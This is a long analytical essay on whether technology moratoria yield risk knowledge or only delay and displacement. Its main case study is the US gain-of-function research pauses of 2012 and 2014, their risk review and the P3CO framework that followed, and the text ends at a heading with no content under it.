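# Do technology moratoria produce learning, or only delay and displacement?

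## What a moratorium is, and how to tell learning from delay and displacement

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, meant to be temporary. A legislature can impose one, a funder can withhold money, or the people who do the work can agree to stop. US authorities have placed moratoria on building, government drones, facial recognition and experiments with dangerous viruses. In 2023, a group of public figures signed an open letter asking for a pause on large artificial intelligence (AI) experiments.

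The usual argument for such a stop is that an activity may be dangerous, nobody knows how dangerous, and a stop gives people time to find out before the harm happens. Critics answer that people often learn nothing in that time, so the activity merely starts later, or that the activity never really stopped, because somebody carried it on elsewhere.

### Moratorium, pause and ban

"Pause" and "moratorium" mean the same thing. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which here means experiments expected to make a virus more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. The National Institutes of Health called this a "funding pause" in its notice to applicants, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), and the Congressional Research Service called it a "moratorium" in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza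 Research*.

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no end date. Everyday usage blurs the difference, and the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, defines a moratorium as "a temporary ban". The difference matters for the evidence from American cities because most city laws against facial recognition, the software that compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces, are bans. Spivack and Garvie's *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States* (2023) lists ten municipalities that had banned it by July 2020, including San Francisco, Oakland and Boston. The only enacted city moratorium it names is in Springfield, Massachusetts, and the length of that moratorium is unclear. The paper gives an end date of 2025, but the trade news site Biometric Update reported that the council revised that date after some members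 called the period too long.

This limits what the cities can show about pauses. A council that passes a ban doesn't promise a later review or set a question to answer, so the lack of a study afterwards is weak evidence against pauses in general. The bans are better evidence about displacement, though they may lead to more of it than a pause would. A police department can wait out a six-month pause, but a ban with no end date gives it a stronger reason to look for a way around it.

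The distinction between a ban and a moratorium can also become less clear over time, since a council can repeal a ban or keep renewing a moratorium. A Washington State statute on land-use moratoria allows a local government to renew one for six months at a time if it holds a public hearing and makes findings of fact before each renewal.

Much of what can be learned from a moratorium depends on how it ends. Spivack and Garvie separate time-bound moratoria, which end on a set date, from directive moratoria, which also instruct officials to do something. A 2020 Maryland bill would have stopped public and private use of facial recognition for one year, after which the moratorium would have expired without further action by the legislature. A 2019 Massachusetts bill would have kept a moratorium in place until the legislature expressly authorised government use and specified who could use the technology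 and for what. Neither bill required anyone to find anything out, but a 2019 Washington State bill, which lapsed, did. It combined a moratorium on government use with a task force, and it required the attorney general to certify, based on independent tests, that the tools in use had no accuracy or bias problems. That requirement comes close to an exit condition, which is a finding or safeguard, named in advance, that ends the moratorium.

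### Risk knowledge, delay and displacement

Risk knowledge means any finding about a harm's likelihood, severity or prevention that could change the decision to resume. Delay means the activity happens later than it would have, without anyone having learned anything that bears on its risk. Displacement means that, during the stop, the activity continues in another place, organisation, funding stream or form.

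One moratorium can produce learning, delay and displacement. Suppose a government halts a class of laboratory experiments for a year and pays for a study of how often such laboratories have accidents. The study finds that most accidents come from one faulty procedure, and the government requires laboratories to change it before they restart. Some of the halted projects never used that procedure, so the moratorium only delays them by a year. One group moves its experiments abroad rather than wait. It is more useful to ask how much of each result the moratorium produced than whether it "worked", and people who disagree about the second question may still agree on the first.

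Delay can be useful. While police are not using software that sometimes identifies the wrong person, they make no arrests based on it. But this benefit ends when they start using it again, whereas a finding about which searches go wrong would still be useful.

Agreement on new rules is easy to mistake for learning. Land-use law offers the clearest examples, because moratoria there are routinely used to allow time to write rules. The Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* describes temporary development bans as a common way to keep things as they are while regulators write new zoning rules. The building moratorium at Lake Tahoe, the subject of the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, lasted 32 months, until the regional planning agency had adopted a new plan. Signal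 Cleveland reported that Cleveland's council voted 14 to 1 to halt data centre projects until the autumn so that City Hall could write zoning rules for them. Virginia's two-year moratorium on government drones, passed in 2013, had a similar purpose.

Rules of this kind may be well worth a few months' wait, and they may reduce harm if they apply existing knowledge. But a council can decide who needs a permit without learning anything new about the activity's effects, and scientists can learn a great deal about those effects even while the council is deadlocked. A moratorium can also produce both rules and learning. Washington's land-use statute encourages this by allowing a moratorium to last up to a year, rather than the usual maximum of six months, if the local government has a work plan for related studies. The federal pause on virus experiments was accompanied by an assessment of benefits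 and risks, but under its terms it would end when the government adopted a policy, whatever the assessment found.

### The problem of comparison

A study that appears during a moratorium counts as a result of it only if, without the moratorium, researchers would have done the study later or not at all.

San Francisco banned facial recognition in May 2019. That December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests such software, published a study showing that most of the algorithms it had evaluated performed differently for different demographic groups. The order of these events alone does not show that the ban produced this learning. The ban applied only to the city's own agencies, and NIST did not need the city's permission to run tests. Spivack and Garvie cite both events but draw no link between them. Better evidence that the ban led to the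 study would be an instruction, a budget line, or an account from the researchers of why they began when they did.

Attached studies avoid most of this difficulty. These are studies ordered or funded as part of the moratorium, with a set question and a reporting date. But counting only these studies would miss some real effects. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, observe that a proposal to develop land can arouse public interest and so prompt research into what the land is worth undisturbed, even though that research doesn't require any development. A moratorium could similarly prompt research by drawing attention to a question. It may also reduce learning if it stops the experiments that would have measured the risk. Learning should therefore be judged by the net change in knowledge, which is always partly an estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened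 without the moratorium.

The same care applies to delay and displacement when a stopping point was already in sight or work was already going on abroad. When the 2014 pause began, Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* pointed out that a Dutch team had already made a dangerous strain of H5N1 bird flu outside the United States. This shows that such work could be done elsewhere, but it is not evidence that the pause moved any of it abroad.

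### What waiting is worth

Economists have an exact account of when it is better to wait for information before deciding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed it for decisions to build on natural land, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, for a ring road around Paris that would have cut through public forest. Clearing a forest can't be undone, but a road can still be built later, so waiting keeps the choice open. That choice has value if information may arrive in the meantime. Henry proved that a planner who decides using the averages of uncertain outcomes will take the irreversible step too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

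This extra worth is called quasi-option value. According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, a step that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn by waiting. Delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved.

A small example shows how much that matters. A technology is worth +10 if it is safe and −40 if it is harmful, in arbitrary units, and the chance that it is harmful is 0.1. Never using it is worth 0. Waiting lowers the value of any outcome by 1. A test may be ready at the end of the wait. It never flags a safe technology as harmful, and if it shows that the technology is harmful, nobody goes ahead.

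| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 | 5 |
| Wait, and a perfect test arrives | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Wait, and the test catches half the harmful cases | 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 − 1 | 6 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 1 | 4 |
| Wait for a perfect test while a quarter of the harm occurs elsewhere | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 | 7 |

The loss from waiting is the same in every row, so whether waiting beats going ahead depends on what people learn from it. If the test catches a share *f* of the harmful cases, waiting is worth 4 + 4*f*, compared with 5 for going ahead. Waiting is therefore better only when *f* is above one quarter, and with a poorer test it can be worse than not waiting.

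Fisher and Hanemann define quasi-option value as the value of waiting when information will arrive, minus the value of the same wait when none will. With the perfect test, that is 8 − 4 = 4. The advantage of waiting over going ahead is only 8 − 5 = 3, because waiting costs 1. They wrote their paper to correct a critic who had confused these two quantities. Information that one is free to ignore never has negative value, but the net advantage of waiting can easily be negative. If the wait cost 5 instead of 1, the information would still be worth 4, but going ahead at once would yield 5 and waiting only 4. Arrow and Fisher argued that decisions should take irreversibility into account, not that one should always refuse an irreversible step.

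The calculation also holds only if people act on the result. If a government would restart the activity whatever the test showed, the perfect test is worth no more than an empty year, and the value drops back to 4. This is why the definition ties risk knowledge to the decision to resume and excludes even excellent science that has no bearing on that decision.

Knowing how to prevent a harm can be worth more than knowing how to detect it. Suppose the wait produces a safeguard instead of a test, and the safeguard makes half of the harmful cases safe. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 − 1 = 6.5, compared with 6 for the test that catches half, because people can use the repaired technology instead of abandoning it.

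Much of the case for waiting depends on the harm being irreversible. If users could withdraw a harmful technology after losing 5 instead of 40, going ahead would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, more than waiting for even a perfect test. The case weakens further where some knowledge comes only from use, a possibility that *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes in its model. Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD's example is global warming, which continues while governments postpone controls until the science improves.

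Displacement enters the sum as harm that the stop fails to prevent. With the perfect test, a quarter of the harm occurring elsewhere takes the value from 8 to 7, and at three quarters waiting is worth 5, no better than going ahead. (The harm elsewhere might teach something too, though that is an expensive way to learn.)

Estimates of quasi-option value for real cases are scarce, even in environmental economics, where the idea began. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of how to value a forest. For AI, nobody has measured even how productively safety research turns extra time into protection. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research, and argues that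 extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection.

### Questions to put to each case

What a moratorium produced is therefore something to establish from its details, and five questions bring out most of them.

1. What did the moratorium stop? A halt to new grants is narrower than a halt to experiments, and a law against buying software may leave officials free to use somebody else's.
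2. Who could continue? A city binds its own agencies, a funder binds those who take its money, and everyone outside that circle may carry on lawfully.
3. Who studied what, and who paid? A task force on paper may never meet. In 2020 Washington's governor vetoed the part of a facial recognition law that created one, on the ground that the budget contained no money for it.
4. What ended the stop? It may have been a date, a new set of rules, a finding about the risk, or a change of political mood. Only a finding shows directly that knowledge decided the matter, though knowledge may also have shaped the rules.
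5. Where did the activity go? Here one needs to know what was already going on elsewhere before the stop began, and whether it grew.

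## What the pauses on gain-of-function research stopped, and what was studied

Gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses has had two well-documented moratoria. Virologists agreed to the first among themselves in 2012, and the US government imposed the second in 2014 by withholding funding. Both trace back to the same two bird flu experiments, but only the government's pause included a study of the risks.

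### The 2012 moratorium

About half of the people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu have died of it, but only about a thousand people have caught it in two decades because the virus does not pass easily between people. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts how two NIH-funded teams altered the virus and found that it could then travel through the air between ferrets. Nobody had shown before that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other.

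Before either paper was in print, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, at first recommended that the journals leave out the exact changes to the virus. In January 2012 the lead authors and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it covered research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily in mammals, and any experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They defended the work as safe and important, but said they wanted to allow time to find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" it had raised.

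The 60-day moratorium lasted a year. The researchers extended it by almost eight months, and then three of the leading ones called for work to resume, arguing that the conditions for it "have been met in some countries" and were nearly met in others. In January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more declared the moratorium over. Its length seems to have depended on how quickly governments settled their rules, since no research result marked the end.

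Much of the official discussion in those months was about publication. NSABB met behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts, after the researchers had explained unpublished data at a World Health Organization consultation. The board found legal and practical obstacles to printing a censored version and changed its position to support publishing the revised papers in full (NSABB 2012). Officials also worked on safety rules. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) includes an account of the period, which lists new biosafety guidelines from NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a federal framework for deciding which bird flu projects to fund. The framework is dated February 2013, after the moratorium had ended. The account mentions no study of how likely a laboratory escape was.

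Some academics took up that question themselves. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a 2013 modelling study, cited the ferret debate as the reason such assessments had become necessary. The controversy may therefore have prompted some research, but it would have existed without the 2012 moratorium, which produced mostly rules. According to Imperiale and Casadevall (2014), in *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments*, the advisory board did not meet in the two years after the ferret papers came out.

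### What the 2014 pause stopped

Accidents in government laboratories reopened the question. In June 2014, a mishap at the CDC exposed as many as 75 scientists to anthrax, and a few weeks later Food and Drug Administration staff found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). Another federal laboratory mishandled bird flu. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they were evidence about how carefully people work in good laboratories, and the government decided that this evidence changed the balance of risk and benefit for the most dangerous experiments too.

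On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new money for certain projects on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make such a virus more harmful in mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. It did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests seemed likely to have that effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

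That November, in answers to common questions, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped experiments already under way that it funded through contracts, and had asked scientists with grants to pause theirs voluntarily. It also asked researchers who took no federal money to pause, but could not enforce this through the funding pause. It added that the influenza part covered every flu virus, including the mild ones, and that computer modelling and work on isolated genes could continue.

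Accounts differ on how many projects the pause covered. NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that might be covered and asked them to check, so 18 was a provisional count. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote of "two dozen". The best figure is 21, which NIH's director, Francis Collins, gave to reporters when the pause ended in December 2017, after the agency had had three years to work out which projects it covered. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quotes Collins as adding that 10 of the 21 had eventually received money through case-by-case exemptions, which leaves 11 without one.

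Within two months, NIH had exempted five studies on MERS and two on influenza from the pause, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014*, a bulletin from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. These seven are probably among Collins's ten. Few people who worried about an engineered pandemic had work like the MERS studies in mind. The researchers had been trying to adapt the virus to make mice ill, because they needed sick mice to test vaccines and drugs, as KPBS (2014) reported.

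Imperiale and Casadevall used the mouse studies to illustrate their objection to the wording. Flu viruses and coronaviruses often make errors when copying their genes, so anyone who grows one could "reasonably anticipate" that a few of the offspring will gain some new ability, even in a routine experiment. They feared that cautious scientists would stop work the government had never meant to stop, and they proposed that officials look at what an experiment was intended to do. The government advised anyone in doubt to ask the funding agency.

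The fear turned out to be justified, at least in part. In May 2016 Ryan Ritterson, who had worked on the government's risk study, told the advisory board that many researchers had stopped work because they were unsure whether the pause applied to them. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) records his suggestion that agencies name a contact person who could tell investigators if the pause did not apply to them. The figure of 21 projects therefore leaves out an unknown amount of work that researchers stopped on their own. The pause delayed that work with no safety benefit, except where the scientists' caution was warranted.

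### How the review went

The government had allowed six months for advice and three more for turning the advice into policy. The advice alone took about 19 months.

The review started with a symposium in December 2014 that examined the scientific and technical questions behind the risks and benefits (National Academies, *Gain-of-Function Research*). In May 2015 the NSABB unanimously approved a framework for what a risk study should cover (NSABB, 2015). NIH commissioned that study from Gryphon Scientific, an independent contractor, and an ethics paper from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University. Gryphon released a draft of about a thousand pages in December 2015, a few weeks before the board was to discuss it. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) remarked that nobody could follow the whole analysis in the time allowed, and dealt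 only with the chapter on accidents. The board debated the draft in January 2016, the Academies held a second symposium in March, and the board met again on 24 May to settle its recommendations.

Selgelid's paper, *Gain-of-Function Research*, offered eight considerations for judging a project, including how important the research question is, whether a safer method would answer it, how manageable the risk is, and whether burdens and benefits fall fairly across countries. Most work on a sliding scale, so a riskier experiment needs a more important question. Selgelid presented them as desirable features of a project, not requirements. They help a committee ask sensible questions but don't set a limit on acceptable risk. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) nonetheless said the ethicists were almost the only people who brought new ideas to the January meeting.

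### What Gryphon did

Gryphon Scientific's staff had eight months to assess the risks and benefits. They searched the literature, modeled how outbreaks spread, and interviewed 86 people, including students, senior virologists and officials (Gryphon Scientific, *Additional Interview Data*, 2016). They assessed accidents quantitatively, deliberate misuse partly quantitatively, and benefits qualitatively.

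The accident model was a product of three terms:

risk = chance that someone becomes infected × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm done by a global outbreak

Gryphon compared the risk from an altered virus with the risk from the natural virus it came from. If an alteration doubles the chance that an outbreak escapes control and multiplies the deaths by ten, the risk is twenty times as high. The chance of the original infection is unknown, but it cancels out of the comparison as long as the alteration doesn't change it. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) makes this kind of comparison for altered seasonal flu and estimates an increase of roughly 20 to 30 times. Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, meant the report to be a reference that officials could use to do the same calculation for any proposal.

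The comparison showed that experiments grouped together as gain-of-function research differed widely in how much they raised the risk. Some alterations raised it at least five- or tenfold, which the advisory board considered substantial. Others raised it by a factor of about two, which the board thought was probably within the margin of error, or did not raise it at all. Gryphon judged that a flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would be more dangerous than any natural strain yet identified. In the models, only a small minority of laboratory accidents started a local outbreak, even with very contagious flu, and only a minority of those outbreaks became pandemics.

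Deliberate acts looked more serious than many participants had assumed. An accident usually infects a laboratory worker, whom colleagues can monitor and isolate, whereas a theft might infect a member of the public without anyone noticing. Casagrande calculated that one such event every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents. The study therefore advised giving security as much attention as safety.

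However, a ratio's usefulness depends on its baseline. The draft treated the 1918 virus as the natural comparator for pandemic flu, but that virus was so dangerous that almost nothing looks much worse beside it. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, objected that the 1918 virus should not serve as the threshold of acceptable risk. Gryphon added other comparators to its summaries for the final version. But whether an increase is harmful also depends on the size of the original risk, since doubling a large risk may do more harm than a tenfold increase in a tiny one. The study still could not reliably tell harmful increases from harmless ones.

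Estimating absolute risk requires knowing how often people in laboratories make mistakes, and Casagrande was most open about having hardly any information on this. Records from other industries show that most failures of safety equipment result from ignorance, carelessness or neglect. Respirators, for example, are far more likely to be badly fitted or maintained than to leave the factory defective. Gryphon found little data for biological laboratories beyond animal bites, so it used error rates from other industries. Casagrande concluded that a rigorous estimate of absolute risk was impossible without new research on human error in laboratories, and argued for spending at least as much on that research as the nuclear, chemical and transport industries spend on theirs.

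Inglesby thought the study overstated the benefits of gain-of-function research because it relied on the opinions of people who favoured such work. Corey Meyer of Gryphon told the board that everyone interviewed used both gain-of-function methods and alternatives, and that requests to scientists who used only the alternatives had drawn a weak response. The NSABB (2016) minutes also record a complaint from Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist, that the study did not address the consequences of the pause itself. The study's assignment did not include this, so although it ran during the moratorium, it collected almost nothing on the moratorium's effects beyond what researchers mentioned in interviews.

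### A test of the review: how likely is a pandemic from a laboratory?

Well before Gryphon reported, opponents and defenders of the research had published estimates of its danger that were very far apart. If the review increased knowledge of the risk, it should have brought the two sides closer, or at least shown which was wrong.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Inglesby had based their estimates on records of past infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment. According to a summary of the dispute by Daniel Rozell, which Selgelid quotes, they put the chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. Using separate records from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, they estimated the chance at 0.05% to 0.6% per worker per year. Fouchier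 started from the same data, accounted for the special precautions in the Rotterdam laboratory, and concluded that a pandemic would occur once in 33 billion years.

| Estimate | What it refers to | Chance of a pandemic per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, BSL-3 infection records | One laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, institute records | One worker | 0.05% to 0.6% |
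| Fouchier | Research with Fouchier's precautions | About 0.000000003% |
| Gryphon | Accidents in all such US research | 0.002% to 0.1% |

Rozell's summary gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Both ends of that range use the higher probability of a pandemic, 0.1%, multiplied by death tolls of 2 million and 1.4 billion. With the lower probability, 0.01%, the bottom of the range would be 200. Most of the spread comes from the death toll, which varies by a factor of 700, while the probability varies by a factor of ten.

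If Fouchier's figure is also read as a rate for one laboratory, it is between 3 million and 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. They disagree mainly about which laboratories' records to use in estimating the chance of an infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many laboratories to estimate the risk at another. Fouchier considered that record a poor guide to a purpose-built facility with its own containment features and staff health checks, and told the board in January 2016 that there had been no recorded laboratory infection with the viruses in question.

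Fouchier had a point about the choice of records, because infection rates vary a great deal from one set to another, and estimates of pandemic risk vary with them. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 11 laboratory infections reported to the CDC from 2004 to 2010, none of which killed anyone or spread further, and about 10,600 US workers with approved access to the most closely regulated pathogens. Over seven years, that is roughly 0.015% per worker per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure of 0.6% for a pandemic implies an infection rate at least forty times as high, even if every infected worker started one. The comparison is crude, because many approved workers may seldom handle a live pathogen and some infections go unreported.

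The figure of 33 billion years is much harder to defend. Cutting a risk ten-million-fold would take, for instance, seven safeguards that each reduce it tenfold and fail for unrelated reasons. In practice, failures tend to share causes. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if half the failures of each come from the same exhausted worker neglecting both, they fail together about once in 200. Stephen Eubank of Virginia Tech warned the board about assuming independence in connection with Gryphon's models, and Casagrande's material on human error is a reason to take the warning seriously.

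Fouchier's calculation could also be mistaken. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that his reasoning has a serious flaw and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.01%, is right instead. This alone adds a risk of one in 10 billion per year, more than three times Fouchier's whole estimate, and no laboratory has a safety record long enough to justify that much confidence in the calculation.

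*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an estimate from Gryphon's report of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in US research of this type would cause a pandemic, and gives 4 million to 80 million deaths for an outbreak of natural flu from a laboratory. If ten American laboratories did such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's method would give 0.1% to 1% per year for the country, so the two ranges would meet only at 0.1%. Even the bottom of Gryphon's range, divided among ten laboratories, is tens of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure.

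Casagrande did not think the review could support a finding against Fouchier. At the January meeting he called the absolute estimates the weakest part of the study, said they should not be the basis for policy, and described the true rate of human error as unknown. Others have used the estimates anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles the range to allow for deliberate misuse, multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, and arrives at 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The review did not bring the two sides closer. Inglesby asked for better accident data from the United States and abroad, and Fouchier still called any absolute estimate hypothetical. The review did establish that the missing measurement was the rate of human error.

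### What the advisory board recommended

Discussion led the board's working group to revise its January 2016 draft in May. The January draft defined research "of concern" by three properties, one of which was that the resulting virus would probably resist control measures. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, argued that a highly transmissible virus was worrying whether or not existing measures worked against it. The May draft dropped resistance as a separate test and kept the other two: the virus would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and would probably cause serious illness or death. It also stated that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks, though the group declined to list any.

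The group found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. For that subset, it recommended a further review before funding and eight principles that a project should satisfy. For example, the project should have scientific merit and no safer alternative that is equally good, and the institution should be able to respond quickly to an accident. The group also wanted some way to extend oversight to privately funded work. After the second Academies symposium, it added a recommendation for a public advisory body to monitor the policy.

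The draft addressed the gap in the evidence by recommending that the government consider developing a system to collect and analyse data on laboratory accidents. At the May meeting, Ritterson asked for such a system to include near misses, and Patrick Fitch, a board member, suggested also collecting the decisions of institutional review committees. These were still proposals for the future 19 months into the pause.

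### What was new, and what nobody commissioned

Gryphon's ranking of experiments counts as knowledge about risk. It gave officials grounds for allowing some categories of work and holding back others. The working group used it this way when it judged that studies commonly used to choose vaccine strains did not carry significant risk. The security chapter was also useful because it brought together information that, in the group's view, nobody had presented in one place before.

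Nearly all of this work analyzed what was already known, though. Gryphon drew on past epidemics, published experiments, models and other industries' error rates. The 86 interviews were new, but they supplied opinions and recollections, and the working group found that the report did not always make clear how reliable they were. Nobody ran an experiment, surveyed accidents across laboratories or watched people at work to measure the quantity the argument depended on.

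The pause probably brought the evaluation forward, although ordering it without a halt might have done the same. The government ordered the evaluation in the document that announced the pause, which is fairly direct evidence of a connection. Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American in January 2015 that an earlier debate had stalled while the research continued, and that the pause was at last an opportunity to have it. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* offers a supporting comparison. The board had approved a framework for overseeing risky biology in June 2007, when no experiments were on hold, and almost five years passed before the ferret papers forced the government to turn it into policy. Imperiale and Casadevall replied in effect that officials could have convened the board at any point in the two years before October 2014, but officials had not done so.

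Researchers could have studied human error from the first day of the pause. Trained staff could have carried out ordinary procedures with harmless material while observers recorded how often they tore a glove, wore a respirator incorrectly or skipped a step. The pause did not prevent this, because such a study requires no dangerous virus, and work on natural strains was continuing anyway. Casagrande called for research on these questions in February 2016, 22 months before the pause ended.

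Accident reporting would have needed more thought, because infections are too rare to count directly. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* gives Klotz's count for 2017 of 14 laboratories working on bird flu altered to spread through the air. If each laboratory had an average of one infection in 500 years of operation, three years of perfect reporting from all 14 would cover 42 laboratory-years and have a 92% chance of recording no infections. Both sides could have interpreted that result as they liked. A lesser mistake that happens five times a year in each laboratory would be recorded about 210 times in the same period. Ritterson's near misses matter because they are common enough to measure and show which safeguards fail together.

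Even good data of this kind would have left part of the dispute unresolved. A measured error rate would supply the first term in Gryphon's product, but the other two depend on how an altered virus would behave in people, which animal experiments cannot reliably predict. Casagrande also suspected that much of the disagreement came from different views of how much risk is acceptable, which no measurement can settle. But the data would have tested Fouchier's claim about precautions and Lipsitch and Inglesby's use of general infection records, and could have undermined either. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, published in March 2026, still introduces the problem with a count of incidents, more than 50 documented human-caused exposures between 1975 and 2016. Calculating an accident rate from that count would require knowing how much work was being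 done and how many accidents went unrecorded.

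## How the gain-of-function pause ended, and where the research went

The government ended the funding pause by adopting a procedure for reviewing risky projects. On 9 January 2017, OSTP, the White House science office, issued its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), which told federal agencies to set up reviews along the lines the advisory board had proposed the year before. ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), said that adopting the guidance would satisfy the requirements for lifting the pause. HHS, NIH's parent department, took eleven more months to write its own version, which it published on 19 December 2017. NIH lifted the pause the same day, 38 months after it began, with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

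Funding could resume without any finding about risk, and when it did, the rate of human error in laboratories was still unknown.

### How the new review worked

Officials call the new procedure P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied it only to enhanced pathogens that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and viruses that scientists altered during disease surveillance or vaccine production.

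A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. The funding agency then judged whether the project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. If so, the agency referred it to a department panel whose members covered science, biosafety, security, law, ethics and other fields. The panel applied eight criteria and was to recommend against any project that failed one of them. It could also recommend approval if the scientists changed an experiment or added safeguards. The funding agency made the final decision.

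Review therefore depended on referral, and referrals were rare. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that the panel had reviewed three proposals by January 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. All three came from NIH. Collins had counted 21 paused projects, 11 of which never received an exemption. Even if all three referrals came from those 11, at least eight never reached the panel. Some may have lapsed during the pause, and NIH may have decided that others did not meet the new definition.

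Two of the three were the bird flu projects that had started the controversy. *Science* reported in February 2019 that the panel had approved work by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, and that Kawaoka expected to begin within weeks. By then, the work had been stopped for more than four years.

Michael Imperiale, a virologist and co-author of the 2014 critique of the pause, told Undark (*The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*) that the count is low simply because studies that might produce an enhanced pandemic virus are rare. GAO was less sure. Its *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found gaps that could let such research escape review. GAO's main remedy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, was a written standard for what "reasonably anticipated" means. Imperiale and Casadevall had complained about that phrase in 2014, and it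 was still undefined after three years of pause and five of P3CO.

### What the framework took from the review

Much of the text did come from the review. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, traces the eight criteria to the advisory board's 2016 principles, most of which the government copied unchanged. The two-part definition of a dangerous pathogen also came from the board. But the board reached that definition by argument, and a sensible committee could have written most of the criteria in 2012, before any of the research for the review was done.

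The exemption for vaccine work is the part of the framework most clearly linked to a finding, since it fits the working group's reading of Gryphon's analysis. The board later stopped supporting even this exemption. In a policy review requested by the government, NSABB (2023) recommended removing the blanket exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work, and it considered the definition of a dangerous pathogen too narrow.

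Where the government did change the board's wording, it made the test easier to pass. The board had wanted funders to look for safer methods that would give "the same or very similar information". The government's criterion rules out a project only if a safer and equally effective method would address "the same question". Evans argues that almost any experiment can meet this criterion, because a different method nearly always answers a slightly different question. According to Evans, Gryphon's assessment of benefits found research of this kind uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza, and 3 of 13 in coronaviruses. For most goals, then, other research could have helped, though perhaps without answering the same question, as the government's criterion requires.

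In at least one case, reviewers were stricter than Evans feared. In 2018 Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, proposed testing whether certain mutations would help H7N9 bird flu spread between ferrets. After a three-year review, officials rejected the proposal and allowed only work on a weakened strain. Sutton told Undark that he could not use the weakened strain to learn whether the mutations made the virus transmissible, which had been the purpose of the study.

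The framework allowed for later learning, since HHS and the White House could release a pathogen from review if new information about its risks or benefits justified it. But it provided no money to gather that information.

### Where the research went

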